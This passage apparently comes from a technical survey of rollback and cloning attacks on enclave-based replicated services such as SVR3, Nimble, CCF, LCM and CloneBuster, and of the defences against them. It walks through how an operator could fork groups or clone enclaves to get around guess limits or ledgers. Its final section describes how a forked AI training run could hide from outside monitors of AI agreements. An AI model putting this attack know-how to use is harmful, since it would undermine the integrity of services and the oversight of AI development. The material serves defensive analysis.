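A leader without the entry may still win an election, but it cannot get a quorum to accept a different entry. The group then stops, and the attacker gets no further guesses. Connell and colleagues proved that SVR3 is safe if the attacker rolls back at most s members. They did not try to guarantee progress during an attack.

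An attacker could also restore an old copy of only the memory page that holds one user's guess count, leaving the log unchanged. To prevent this, each member keeps a tree of hashes that covers the log, the database and a count of the entries it has applied. It updates a guess count only if all three match the same top hash. To restore an old count, the attacker would have to restore the log as well, and the protections above would then apply.

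Signal includes s in the attestation, so the messaging app can refuse a service with a lower value.

### What newer protocols achieve

Chimera, by Liu and colleagues, prevents the double vote with only 2f + 1 members. Each member's votes are protected by a counter that rises by exactly one whenever the member's term rises. In the Raft example, B would restart with a file from term 4 and find its counter at 5. It would enter term 5 but not vote in it, so C could not win. If an ordinary crash occurs between the counter update and the file write, the same rule makes B miss one vote but does not lock it out. The protection depends on a sound counter and on another mechanism to keep out clones.

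Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, in *Pallas and Aegis*, cover clones as well. Their protocol, Pallas, allows for f members whose operator may roll back or clone the enclave, and u more whose enclaves have crashed. It needs

N = 2(f + u) + 1

members, or five for f = u = 1. A restarted enclave has to apply to rejoin, and the group admits only one instance per member at a time. Pallas remains consistent even if every enclave crashes. To resume work after more than u have crashed together, it needs f to be no larger than u. In tests across several regions, it handled up to 41% more transactions than existing protocols, with up to 29% less delay.

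Not every member may have an enclave at all. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Fault Lines*, study groups of n members in which only m have one. They prove that such a group can tolerate f Byzantine members only if

f < max(n/3, m/2).

In a group of nine, the limit stays at two with up to six enclaves, then rises to three with seven and four with nine. Having fewer than seven enclaves is still useful because they can make the protocol faster. But Wen and colleagues assume that something else prevents rollback and forking, so an enclave that can vote twice should not be counted in m.

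### Members that fail together

These formulas count members, but attacks often affect many members at once. A flaw in one type of processor exposes every machine that uses it, and a cloud provider can restart all the machines it runs. Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pirateship*, therefore count platforms, which are sets of members that an attacker could compromise together. Their formula is

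N ≥ 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1.

The group must survive c ordinary crashes, stay consistent even if f_safe members are compromised, and keep working even if f_live members are compromised. With c = 2, f_safe = 2 and f_live = 0, the formula gives seven members, the size of Signal's groups.

Suppose the largest platform has three members. To stay consistent if an attacker takes over that platform, the group needs 3 + 1 = 4 members, but any outage stops it because all four have to answer. To keep working through the takeover and one additional crash, it needs

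2 × (1 + 3) + 3 + 1 = 12.

Continued operation under attack is much more expensive than consistency, so many services do without it.

The Pirateship protocol confirms transactions as quickly as a crash-tolerant group and checks them afterwards with larger Byzantine quorums, without sending extra messages. The check never falls more than a fixed distance behind, so a fork can affect only the most recent entries. Clients can wait for the check before they rely on a sensitive transaction.

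The next table compares the sizes. The third column gives the size when every limit in the formula is two. The limits count different things, so a higher number does not mean a worse design.

| Design | Members | Every limit at two | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Raft in enclaves | 2f + 1 | 5 | No member returns to old state |
| Agreement without trusted storage | 3f + 1 | 7 | At most f members roll back or fall silent |
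| Restart-rollback model | max(M_R, F) + F + 1 | 5 | Restarted members mark their replies; reads may wait |
| Register | 2k + min(b, r) + 1 | 7 | Members know that they have restarted |
| SVR3, with c crashes | 2c + s + 1 | 7 | At most s members roll back; the group may stop under attack |
| Chimera | 2f + 1 | 5 | Sound counters and no clones |
| Pallas | 2(f + u) + 1 | 9 | At most f hostile hosts |
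| Partial enclaves | n ≥ 3f + 1 or m ≥ 2f + 1 | 7, or 5 with enclaves | Another mechanism prevents forking |
| Pirateship | 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1 | 11 | The platforms really are independent |

Dinis and colleagues say that M_R, the limit on the number of rolled-back members, should be at least the number of members in the largest administrative domain. If one company runs every member, M_R equals the size of the group, and the write quorum would have to be larger than the group, however many members it has. Such a group needs a design whose safety does not depend on how many members the operator restarts, such as one that uses counters kept by someone else or one that removes members from the group when they stop.

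Who counts as the operator depends on the attack. An attacker needs only the account that manages the machines to restart them from old disks, so members on three clouds under one administrator still have a single operator. Tampering with running memory requires physical access. Each of Signal's groups runs in one provider's cloud, and the choice of s = 2 rests on a judgement that nobody at that provider will tamper with three servers in different places at once. If that judgement is wrong, users still have some protection, because Connell and colleagues split each key across three clouds with different kinds of enclave, and an attacker has to defeat all three.

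## Restarting and replacing members without creating a second group

If an operator can set up a second group that customers mistake for the first, the two groups can confirm contradictory updates even if no member has returned to an old state. An operator can try this when the group first starts, when a member restarts or leaves, and after a failure large enough to require rebuilding the group.

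### Two groups from one program

In ROTE, the members store one another's counters, and a trusted administrator sets up the group. Suppose instead that there is no administrator, and members accept any enclave with the right measurement. An application that keeps an account has saved six versions of its state, and the balance fell from 100 in version 5 to 0 in version 6.

1. The operator starts a second set of members on the same machines. They attest one another, find the right measurement, and form a group whose counters all start at 0.
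2. The operator starts a fresh copy of the application, connects it to the second group and sends it harmless updates until its counter there reaches 5.
3. The operator restarts the application, connects it to the second group and supplies the old file marked 5. The numbers match, and the account has 100 to spend again.

Every attestation in this attack is valid because both groups run the same program. Creating the second group has the same effect as the complete reset that Matetic and colleagues name as the only way to defeat ROTE, but the first group keeps running.

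A newly started enclave cannot detect on its own whether an earlier group exists, so it needs outside evidence. ROTE's administrator provides this evidence by approving the members of only one group, but Niu and colleagues object that everyone must then trust a single party.

Nimble, the ledger service whose enclaves are called endorsers, gives each group an identity that customers can store. It is a hash of the list of the first endorsers' public keys:

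id = H(pk1, pk2, pk3).

An endorser accepts such a list only once, and only if its own key is on it. It then includes the group's identity in everything it signs. A second group has different keys and therefore a different identity, so an application that has stored the first identity rejects the second group's signatures.

This works only if all customers use the same identity for the group. Angel and colleagues assume the identity is public. If customers instead learn it privately from the operator, the operator can give them different identities. An application also must not read the identity from a file that the operator can edit. The developer can include it in the measured configuration, or the customer can send it to the enclave with the decryption keys.

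Narrator uses a blockchain entry to establish which group is genuine. During setup, one enclave acts as leader, and the leader and other members attest one another. Niu and colleagues chose a type of blockchain in which a known committee signs every block, and confirmed blocks are final as long as fewer than a third of the committee is malicious. An enclave can check those signatures itself, without following the whole chain over the operator's network.

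Using the blockchain only for setup also saves money. Niu and colleagues estimate that a million state updates cost over $10,000 if every update goes on a blockchain, and under $100 with Narrator.

### Rejoining under a new name

A member that restarts with old state can undermine an existing group. Ephemeral identities prevent this, because a restarted enclave has a new key and cannot sign as the member it used to be. Decentralized Thoughts points out that this works only if the enclave's running memory is safe from rollback.

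Every restart also changes the list of valid keys, and all members and clients have to agree on the new list. The group can update the list itself while a majority stays up. If fewer members remain, the group has to either stop or ask an outside party to decide on the new list, which makes its security depend on that party.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's CCF implements this. A crashed member applies as a new member instead of resuming from its disk. The group checks its attestation against a list of permitted program versions, then adds it to the membership through a ledger entry.

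While the membership is changing, electing a leader or confirming an entry requires a majority of the old list and a majority of the new one. Suppose A, B and C are handing over to D, E and F. The new three cannot act alone until the change is confirmed, which takes at least two of the old three. The leader then adds a second entry that marks the old members as retired. The operator can safely shut them down only after this, because every future leader will then have the change in its log.

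In CCF, all members share a private key that identifies the service to its users, and any member can answer read-only requests from its own copy of the data. An auditor should check whether a retired member erases its copy of the key. If it doesn't, an operator might be able to keep the retired member running in isolation and send it users' queries.

### What each way of recovering costs

Liu and colleagues sort published methods of recovering a member into four categories: checking its saved state against a trusted counter, fetching state from the other members, using larger quorums, and rejoining as a new member. Their design, Chimera, combines the first two.

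They built a version of each on the same Raft software and tested recovery in a group of 21 members on a local network. Each member had 5 gigabytes of log entries, and ten members restarted while clients kept sending requests. Without protection, a member recovered in 6.15 seconds, almost all of which it spent loading its log from disk.

| Method | Overhead in normal operation | Time to recover |
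|---|---|---|
| Trusted counter | Two extra rounds of messages per update | 6.32 s |
| State from other members | None | 24.53 s, plus a wait of two terms |
| Larger quorums | More members to reach for each update | Same as without protection |
| Rejoining as a new member | None | 117.02 s |
| Chimera | Counter updates at elections and role changes | 6.43 s, or about 18 s without a shortcut |

A restarted member can recover the log from the other members, because a majority has a copy of every confirmed entry. But they can't reliably tell it how it voted, so it has to sit out two terms to avoid voting twice. A term is the period between leader elections and can last from tens of seconds to days. Larger quorums let a member return quickly, even though its state may be old, because they ensure that enough other members are up to date.

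A member that rejoins under a new key has to copy everything again. At the speed in this test, a terabyte would take about six and a half hours. CCF shortens the wait by letting a new member start from a snapshot and fetch only the later entries.

Chimera protects each member's votes with a counter and restores the log from disk and from the other members. If the leader has not changed, a restarted follower can use the shortcut in the table. The leader tracks which entry each follower needs next, so the follower can resume from there without first fetching everything it missed.

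Chimera also lets a crashed leader resume without waiting for an election. A second counter goes up whenever a member switches between follower and leader, so an odd value after a restart shows that the member crashed as leader. The restarted leader moves to a new term and asks the other members for their latest entries. Each reply counts as a vote in that term. With f + 1 replies, the leader adopts the most recent log and continues. If it stayed in the old term, it might lose an unconfirmed entry and then create a different one with the same position and term, and the two would be indistinguishable in Raft.

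A model checker found no violation of Chimera's guarantees within the range it explored. But the design assumes that no more than f members are down at once, and it works only with a fixed list of members. Liu and colleagues explain that support for changing the list is hard to add because a restarted member needs the current list to recover its log safely, but the newest list may exist only in that log.

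### When a quorum's newest answer is too old

Restarting a member by fetching its state from others can be unsafe, even if the member asks a quorum and takes the newest version it finds. Keshavarzi and colleagues give an example with three members, A, B and C, and quorums of two. The group stores a single value, currently "old", and a client wants to change it to "new".

1. C receives the update first, stores "new" and acknowledges it.
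2. C restarts and loses its memory. It asks A and B, which have not received the update yet, and goes back to "old".
3. B receives the update, stores "new" and acknowledges it.
4. The client has acknowledgements from B and C, so it treats the update as complete.
5. Another client reads from A and C. Both return "old".

The client counted an acknowledgement from before C's restart, even though only B still held the new value. ROTE's second round of messages catches this error, but it also means that an update may never finish.

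TEE-Rex, the protocol by Keshavarzi and colleagues, gives each member an incarnation number that goes up with every restart. Each member also keeps a crash vector, which lists the highest incarnation number it has seen from every other member. In the example, C acknowledges the update as incarnation 1. After the restart, C asks B for its state as incarnation 2, and B records the new number in its crash vector. When B later acknowledges the update, it attaches this vector. The vector shows the client that C has restarted since acknowledging the update, so the client discards C's acknowledgement and sends C the update again.

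The client receives this information because the members that C queries during recovery overlap with every quorum that could complete the update. In case B also restarts between steps 2 and 3 and loses C's new number, C stores the number with a write quorum before requesting any state, and B recovers it from that quorum.

Members cannot keep incarnation numbers on disk, since an operator could roll those back too. A restarting member instead reads its last number from the others, adds one, and reserves the result with a write quorum before using it. Even if it crashes halfway, it will not use the same number for two runs.

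TEE-Rex never returns an outdated value, however many members lose their state. To guarantee that requests also finish, it needs

n ≥ d + c + 1

members, where d is the number that never come back for good and c, which is at least d, is the number that crash at all. With five members, one can be permanently lost and two others can restart. More can restart if the crashes are far enough apart for each member to recover before the next one fails.

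Keshavarzi and colleagues found the same kind of error in earlier published designs and report that practical versions of well-known replication protocols had it too. Anyone reviewing a recovery procedure should therefore check what happens to acknowledgements a member sent before it crashed. TEE-Rex covers only stored values that clients read and overwrite, so a group that must agree on the order of requests needs more than this protocol.

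### How Nimble replaces its endorsers

Nimble cannot restart an endorser, so the operator has to replace failed ones before a majority fails. The usual method, which CCF follows, is to record the membership in the replicated data. That would force Nimble to put the updates to all its ledgers in a single order, which would slow it down. Changing the membership separately for each ledger is also impractical, since there may be millions of ledgers.

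Nimble therefore moves all ledgers at once from the old endorsers to an entirely new set. Suppose e1, e2 and e3 are handing over to e4, e5 and e6. The operator's coordinator, which nobody has to trust, starts the new endorsers and collects their public keys. It then takes three steps:

1. **Finalize.** The coordinator sends the list of new keys to the old endorsers. Each one signs a statement that contains the group's identity, the old list, the new list and the latest entry of every ledger it holds. It then erases its signing key. If the coordinator asks again, the endorser can only repeat the same statement. The coordinator needs statements from two of the three.
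2. **Initialize.** The coordinator gives the new endorsers the group's identity, the old list of keys and the state they should start from. They accept these without checking them and sign a statement of what they received, but they do not answer customers yet.
3. **Activate.** The coordinator gives each new endorser the statements from a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. The endorser starts work only if the old endorsers named exactly its own group as their successor, a majority of its own group holds the same state, and that state follows from what the old endorsers held.

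The last check allows for endorsers that have fallen behind. If e1 holds six entries of a ledger and e2 only five, the coordinator supplies the missing sixth entry, and the new endorser confirms that adding it to e2's version gives the same result as e1's. The coordinator cannot start the new group from the fifth entry, because adding entries cannot shorten e1's version. If a customer has a receipt for an entry, a majority of the old group held that entry, so any two finalized endorsers include at least one that held it.

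From then on, the new endorsers sign under the original identity and include the list of their keys in every signature. A customer who has been offline for several replacements still needs only the identity. They ask for the current list, check that attested endorsers hold those keys, and verify that a majority signed.

### An attempt to appoint two successors

An operator who wants two live groups could prepare two successors, P with endorsers e4, e5 and e6, and Q with e7, e8 and e9. Each successor needs statements from two of the three old endorsers, and each old endorser signs only one. The table shows what the operator can do with them:

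| e1 names | e2 names | e3 names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | Q | P takes over, and Q can never start |
| P | Q | Nobody yet | Neither successor can start yet, and the old group has only one key left |
| P | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | The old group continues with e2 and e3 |

In the middle row, e3 can still decide between P and Q by naming one of them. If it crashes first, the service stops permanently. Two groups cannot issue receipts at the same time in any of the cases, because a successor can start only after a majority of the old group has stopped signing, and the remaining minority cannot produce a valid receipt.

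The operator could also try to include an old endorser in the new group by finalizing e2 and e3 but keeping e1 active alongside e4 and e5. This fails because e1 still attaches the old list of keys to its signatures, so those signatures don't count in the new group. It only makes the new group less reliable, since e4 and e5 must both answer every request.

A finalized endorser's program would refuse further requests even if it kept its key, but erasing the key also protects against processor flaws discovered later. If e1 and e2 kept their keys, an attacker who learned to read the memory of their type of processor could take the keys and sign new receipts under the old list. A customer who had missed the replacement would have no reason to reject those receipts.

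The protocol depends on attestation remaining trustworthy. A customer accepts any current list whose keys belong to attested endorsers, because genuine endorsers check the handover before they use the group's identity. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, like the one WireTap extracted from SGX, could fabricate a whole group of endorsers that skipped this check. The computer-checked proof mentioned earlier covers Nimble's core protocol, while Angel and colleagues give a written proof sketch for the replacement procedure.

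### Downtime and new code

No customer can use the ledgers during a replacement. In tests with groups of three endorsers, the replacement took 0.8 seconds for 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds for a million, and transferred 1.7 gigabytes in the larger case. Angel and colleagues suggest dividing the ledgers among several groups of endorsers, so that one failure interrupts only some ledgers. The coordinator does not start a replacement by itself, so the provider needs a monitoring system that detects failed endorsers in time.

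Replacement is harder when the new endorsers run a new version of the program. Normally each endorser checks that the others have the same measurement as its own, which would block any update. Angel and colleagues sketch an alternative in which the provider keeps the signed statements and a copy of the code from every replacement, and customers review each change and decide whether to accept it.

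The customers still can't rule out that an attacker exploited a flaw in the old version before the update, and Angel and colleagues know of no way to prove that the update came first. In CCF, the organisations that govern the service vote on which program versions may join, and the ledger records their signed votes.

### When most members are gone

If a majority of members lose their memory, the survivors cannot determine which updates the others had confirmed. The group can then either stop permanently, which is safe, or resume from a saved state that people choose, which may lack the latest updates. No protocol can avoid this choice if the lost members held the only trustworthy record of the newest state.

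The operator can cause such a failure at any time by switching off the machines. If recovery then started automatically from whatever files the operator supplied, the operator could force a rollback by supplying an old backup. So someone other than the operator has to approve the state the group recovers from, and customers have to be able to see that a recovery took place.

In Nimble, as described earlier, the customer decides, and can check from the receipts that a copy offered by the provider is genuine. Customers who keep no copies of their own can accept the provider's, but then they can rely only on the signatures of earlier endorsers. Angel and colleagues consider this acceptable after, for example, a natural disaster that is publicly known to have taken down the data centres. Customers can confirm the disaster from news reports, but they still can't tell from those reports whether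 the provider's copy is the latest.

CCF can restart from a single surviving copy of its ledger. The governing organisations, called members of the consortium, have to take part:

1. The operator starts one or more enclaves in recovery mode and gives them the ledger files. They create a new service key, which gives the service a new identity, and restore the unencrypted part of the data.
2. A consortium member proposes to open the recovered service. The proposal names both the old identity and the new one.
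3. The members vote. Under the default rules, a strict majority of the consortium has to agree.
4. Members submit their shares of a recovery key. Any k of the n shares are enough to reconstruct it inside an enclave, while fewer than k reveal nothing. The key unlocks the secret that encrypts the private data.

Suppose the operator has a complete ledger with 120 entries and a shortened copy with 100, and starts a recovery from each. Each recovered service has its own new identity. If the members approve the service with 120 entries, the operator cannot use their signed votes to open the other one, because the proposal they approved names the identity of the 120-entry service.

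The members could still approve a shortened copy of the ledger by mistake, because it is also valid if it ends with one of the group's signatures. They need evidence from elsewhere, such as a user's receipt for entry 110. Howard and colleagues state that disaster recovery may lose confirmed transactions, and that the new identity is meant to make this clear to users.

Users will see the change only if their software remembers the old identity and stops when it encounters a new one. A program that downloads the current certificate from the operator each time would connect to the recovered service as usual. A consortium can also change its voting rules, and could let one member add or remove enclaves alone, even if that member also operates the machines. An auditor should read the current rules and ask who holds the recovery shares.

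### Rollbacks on purpose

Administrators may also want to return to an earlier state when nothing has been lost. In Rebound, the 2025 design by Burke and colleagues for such cases, the attested service that logs each rollback also authorizes it. The service keeps three collections of records: the versions of every object, the named snapshots and a log of all actions. It combines their top hashes into one,

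R = H(H_versions ‖ H_snapshots ‖ H_log),

and seals R with the current value of a trusted counter. To carry out a rollback, the service:

1. looks up the requested version and checks it against the latest R;
2. checks that no administrator has withdrawn the version;
3. records the planned rollback in the log;
4. adds the old content as a new version, with a pointer to where it came from;
5. records that the rollback is complete, and seals the new R with the next counter value.

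When administrators withdraw a version, the service keeps the version's entry and adds a marker called a tombstone. If it deleted the entry, nobody could tell whether an administrator had withdrawn the version or an attacker had removed the entry from storage.

An operator could try to interfere by crashing the service during these steps. If the counter is at 6, repeated crashes might leave several unfinished candidates for version 7. When the service recovers, it follows a rule from Ariadne and raises the counter by two, to 8, so none of the candidates matches. The service may still find several possible states in storage to recover from, and Burke and colleagues leave the rules for choosing among them to future work.

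A dishonest administrator with the right permissions can still order a rollback but cannot hide it, because the log entry is part of the sealed state. That may be enough for a software release, since colleagues can find the entry and reverse the change. It isn't enough for a PIN guard, because an administrator who reset the guess count often enough would learn the PIN, and colleagues would only find out from the log afterwards. Rebound enforces a policy on who may roll back what, but the customer has to write it, and a policy for a PIN guard should exclude the guess count from rollback altogether.

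## Detecting a fork that was not prevented

Some systems make it likely that someone will discover a fork, rather than blocking every one. Rebound's log similarly exposes a dishonest administrator only afterwards. Detection avoids the slow hardware or extra rounds of messages that prevention adds to each update. It can also serve as a backup if prevention fails.

### When finding out later is enough

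Late detection is enough if someone can still undo the harm. If two clones of an account enclave each pay out the same 100, a bank that finds out the next morning may be able to reverse one payment. Pirateship, the protocol that rechecks transactions with larger quorums, offers two levels of confirmation. A "commit" is fast, but the group may later reverse it if an attacker has compromised an enclave. An "audit" takes longer but holds even if the attacker controls some of the hardware platforms. Mishra and colleagues consider attacks on the hardware rare, so a shop might ship a book after the commit but wait for the audit before shipping a car.

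Detecting a fork doesn't make leaked data secret again. An operator who found a PIN by forking the enclave that protects it still knows the PIN after the fork is detected. The victim can choose a new PIN but can't replace other kinds of leaked data, such as a medical record.

The risk of being caught may also deter an operator who could lose contracts or a good reputation. This deterrence requires the victim to have evidence that convinces outsiders, and not every detection method provides it.

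Someone also has to investigate each alarm, because the cause may be a badly timed crash or a planned rollback of the kind Burke and colleagues support. If there was an attack, they have to decide which history to keep because, as Chu and colleagues note, many existing defences detect rollbacks but do not recover from them.

### Clients that remember the history

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), a 2017 system by Brandenburger and colleagues, stores information about the enclave's history on its clients. Each client stores the sequence number of its own latest operation and a hash of the whole history up to that point. The enclave keeps a table of the same two values for every client and saves it with the rest of its encrypted state.

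Suppose a client called Ann sends a request:

1. Ann's software attaches her stored number and hash.
2. The enclave compares them with its entry for Ann and halts if they differ.
3. If they match, the enclave raises the sequence number to t, carries out the operation o and extends the hash of the history:

   h′ = H(h ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i),

   where h is the previous hash and i identifies Ann.
4. It updates Ann's entry and hands its encrypted state to the server for storage. It then returns the result with the new number, the new hash and Ann's previous hash.
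5. Ann's software checks that the previous hash is the one it sent, which ties the reply to this request, and stores the new pair.

A crash can destroy a reply even when there is no attack. Ann's software then resends the request, marked as a retry. If the enclave had already saved the operation, its entry for Ann is ahead of hers, but because the request is marked as a retry, the enclave returns the saved result instead of raising an alarm.

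### How a fork stays hidden from two clients

Ann and Ben work for the same company and share an account with a balance of 100. The history has four operations so far. Ann made the third and Ben the fourth.

1. The operator starts a clone from the latest saved state. Ann stays connected to the original, and the operator connects Ben to the clone.
2. Ann pays 100 to a supplier. The original records this as operation 5, and Ann's software stores the number 5 and the hash h5.
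3. Ben pays 100 to the landlord. The clone still has the full balance, so it accepts the payment and also records it as operation 5. Ben's software stores the number 5 and a different hash, h5′.
4. Ann and Ben continue to work. Each one's values match the table in the enclave they are using, so every check passes.
5. The operator shuts down the clone and connects Ben to the original. Ben's request carries 5 and h5′, but the original has 4 and h4 in its entry for him. It halts.

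The operator can avoid the alarm only by keeping Ann's and Ben's histories separate forever. This property is called fork-linearizability. A service is linearizable if all operations appear to happen one at a time, in a single order that agrees with real time. A fork-linearizable service may split into several such histories, but any two clients that see the same operation have seen the same history before it. Once Ann and Ben have different versions of operation 5, no later operation can appear in both histories.

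According to Brandenburger and colleagues, nothing stronger is possible under rollback attacks if the clients don't communicate directly and the enclave has no trusted permanent memory. Ann and Ben could expose the fork with a phone call, because each has a confirmation numbered 5 and a single enclave would issue that number only once.

LCM detects an ordinary rollback in the same way, but only if a client whose operation was undone sends another request. If the operator restarts the original from the state before Ann's payment, Ben's values still match, and he can continue without an alarm. The rollback goes undetected until Ann sends another request, which she may never do.

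### Waiting until other clients have caught up

LCM also gives clients an earlier warning. Each reply includes the number of the latest stable operation, meaning one that a majority of clients have seen. Other clients count as having seen an operation once they have completed one with a higher number.

With two clients, a majority means both. In the example, Ben completes no further operations on the original, so Ann's payment never becomes stable. If a fork splits five clients into groups of three and two, operations in the group of three can still become stable, but those in the group of two cannot. No client can work on both sides without causing an alarm, so at most one side can have a majority.

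A client can therefore wait for an important operation to become stable before relying on it. The wait may be long, because most of the other clients must first send operations of their own. Clients can shorten it by sending dummy operations at regular intervals. If the number of the latest stable operation stops rising, there may be a fork, but the other clients may also be offline.

### What LCM costs and whom it trusts

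LCM adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. In tests with up to 32 clients, a key-value store with LCM and batching reached 72 to 98% of the throughput it had in an SGX enclave without LCM. An emulated hardware counter with a 60-millisecond delay limited the same store to about 12 operations a second.

In these tests, the store did not wait for data to reach the disk, so a power cut could erase operations that the enclave had already confirmed, and LCM would wrongly treat the loss as an attack. When the store did wait for the disk, the batched store with LCM ran at 71 to 75% of the speed of the batched store without LCM.

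The more serious restriction is that all clients must be honest and trust one another. This rules out a service like the PIN guard, where the operator can pose as a client. The operator could make the guesses on a clone that no honest client contacts, and restore the fake client's number and hash along with the clone's old state.

All clients also share one encryption key with the enclave. A single dishonest client could give this key to the operator, who could then read and forge everyone's messages. Ann's confirmation proves little to a court, because she has the key too and could have made the message herself. A signed receipt from Nimble's endorsers is better evidence, since customers do not have the signing keys.

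### HarborMaster: contradictions between workers

A large computation may run on many enclaves, called workers, that constantly exchange data. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses the dependencies between workers to detect rollbacks, because a rollback violates causality by removing a cause while leaving its effects in place.

Suppose worker A saves version 6 of its state and sends worker B a result computed from it. B uses the result. The operator then restarts A from version 5, and A continues as if version 6 had never existed. B's work still depends on version 6, so B's history contradicts A's.

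In HarborMaster, the workers log such causal relationships, and a separate auditing service checks the logs for violations. The workers therefore avoid most of the coordination that other defences require, without having to write much larger logs. Mishra and colleagues report a logging overhead of 8 to 35% on AMD's confidential virtual machines. The protected system's capacity still grew linearly with the number of workers, as it does without protection.

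The principle suggests that HarborMaster would miss a rollback if the operator restarts A before anyone else has received anything based on version 6, because the remaining logs should then contain no contradiction. This is an inference, so an auditor should test it on the actual system. Such a rollback would do little harm to the cluster's results, because nobody used the lost work. It could still matter if the operator learned something from the discarded run or repeated a random draw until the result was favourable.

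### CloneBuster: clones that compete for the cache

CloneBuster, which Briongos and Soriente published with their survey of SGX applications, lets instances of the same enclave detect one another without relying on clients, a network or an outside party. The instances use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. A program can tell whether its data is still in the cache by timing a read.

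The cache is divided into sets, each with a fixed number of slots (16 on the test machine). Suppose an enclave fills 12 slots of one set with its own data and repeatedly times its reads of that data. If a clone tries to fill 12 slots in the same set, the 24 entries do not fit, so the two instances push each other's data out of the cache and their reads become slower.

Two instances conflict if each fills more than eight of the set's 16 slots. In the tests, filling 12 slots generally gave fewer errors than filling 9 or 16. An enclave that fills all 16 also conflicts with any other program that uses the set. A developer who wants to permit two instances can have each fill six slots, so that two fit and a third causes a conflict.

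The operating system must not be able to direct the two instances to different sets. Ten bits of a memory address select the set. The enclave controls six of these bits and the operating system controls four. CloneBuster fixes its six bits and monitors all

2⁴ = 16

sets that the other four could select. Every instance of the same program therefore watches the same 16 sets, wherever the operating system places its memory.

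A clone can be detected even if the operator pauses one instance while the other runs, because the paused instance finds its data gone when it resumes. This would expose the attack on BI-SGX, in which the operator paused one instance until the other had raised the shared counter.

### How reliable CloneBuster is

CloneBuster detected clones with an F1 score of up to 0.999, where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms. It slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of trusted code.

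The error rates depend on how many cache readings go into each decision and how busy the processor is. These are the results with 12 slots and a neural network that classifies the readings:

| Other software on the machine | Readings per decision | Clones missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| None | 1,024 | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Image processing, processor almost fully loaded | 1,024 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

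Even with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, an enclave should expect one false alarm in every 500 decisions, and it will probably halt each time. So it makes sense to run the detector only while a clone could do harm, for example between raising a counter and sealing the new state.

CloneBuster can't detect a clone on another machine. This limitation matters less for SGX enclaves with sealed state than for enclaves that store nothing and for confidential virtual machines.

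CloneBuster is also designed for an attacker who has taken over the operating system, not for a malicious cloud provider. The enclave needs correct information about the processor, and Briongos and Soriente argue that a provider would not risk its reputation by falsifying it. An auditor who counts the provider as a possible attacker can't rely on that argument.

The prototype has a gap even against the weaker attacker. The first version of SGX gives enclaves no precise clock, so CloneBuster measures time with a second thread that continuously increments a counter. If the operating system slows this thread down, a slow read can look fast. Briongos and Soriente believe an extra check for abnormal readings would solve this, but the prototype does not include one. They also leave open whether an attacker could escape detection by interrupting the instances only occasionally.

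CloneBuster does not detect rollbacks, so an enclave with stored state still needs a counter. Briongos and Soriente suggest CloneBuster could replace the administrator in ROTE or the blockchain in Narrator when a group is set up. Each new member would check that no clone on its own machine is joining at the same time. This check would not detect a second group on different machines.

### Comparing the methods

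| Method | What it observes | When it detects a fork | What the operator must do to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | Each client's latest number and hash | When a client contacts the wrong branch, which may never happen | Keep the clients on each branch apart permanently |
| HarborMaster | Causal links in the workers' logs | When the auditing service checks the conflicting logs | Undo only work that no other worker has used (inferred) |
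| CloneBuster | Competition for space in the cache | After one series of readings, if both instances use the same processor | Run the clone on another machine or disturb the timing |
| Pirateship | Votes from larger quorums | Within a fixed number of ledger entries | Compromise more platforms than the group tolerates |

Some of these methods can prevent harm if the application waits for their result. A client can hold back a large payment until LCM reports it as stable or Pirateship has checked it. An enclave can refuse to release a secret until CloneBuster finishes its readings. An auditor should therefore check how quickly the result arrives and what the application does while it waits.

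### Two groups that never exchange a message

No method can detect a fork if its two sides remain completely separate. Suppose an operator runs two groups, each with its own members, storage and clients, and blocks all contact between them. The members and clients of the first group receive exactly the messages they would if the second group did not exist, so any test that raised an alarm would also raise a false alarm when there was only one group.

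The Decentralized Thoughts (2023) proof of the n/3 bound uses the same kind of argument. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the operator controls how long messages take. Stronger encryption doesn't help either, because every message in both groups is genuine.

To discover the fork, the two groups have to communicate directly or leave traces with a shared witness. The witness is the processor's cache in CloneBuster and the auditing service in HarborMaster. A ledger can also be the witness if both groups have to use the same one. If the operator can start a second auditing service or ledger for the second group, the groups no longer share a witness. The auditor therefore has to find out who chooses the witness and whether each group can verify that it is using the right one.

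Clients can expose a fork by comparing their records, but only if both groups have honest clients. If an operator creates a second group for private use, with no outside clients, nobody on that side can make the comparison.

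## What an operator could gain by forking a training run

If an operator forked an AI training run, the second group of enclaves would have hardly any outside clients to expose it. The training program spends weeks or months reading data and adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Often only the company that operates the machines communicates with them.

A hidden second copy of a training run matters to anyone verifying compliance with AI rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring the use of a model requires monitoring every instance of it, and suggests keeping the weights in a few known places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closest to addressing forked training runs, arguing that state continuity and protection against cloning matter for AI governance because they prevent covert copying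 of models. No published study appears to analyse a forked training run directly, so what follows is inferred from the mechanisms described so far.

### A monitored run on confidential hardware

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) and has agreed to let an outside monitor check the run. The monitor could be a regulator, a foreign government or another company that owns the model. The company is the operator, and the set-up works like this:

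- Every node, meaning one server in the cluster, runs the training program in a confidential virtual machine. Its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, run in a protected mode of their own.
- The program encrypts each checkpoint before it writes it to the company's storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue.
- A key server releases the storage keys to any node whose attestation shows the approved measurement. The company must not control this server, because whoever has the keys can decrypt the checkpoints.
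- The nodes send the monitor signed logs of the data they train on and the queries they answer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the claims that a monitor would want to check, including that particular code, data and checkpoints produced the final weights, and that every model in large-scale use has a declared training history. The logs can support both claims, but only for the nodes that report to the monitor.

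### What GPU protection covers in 2026

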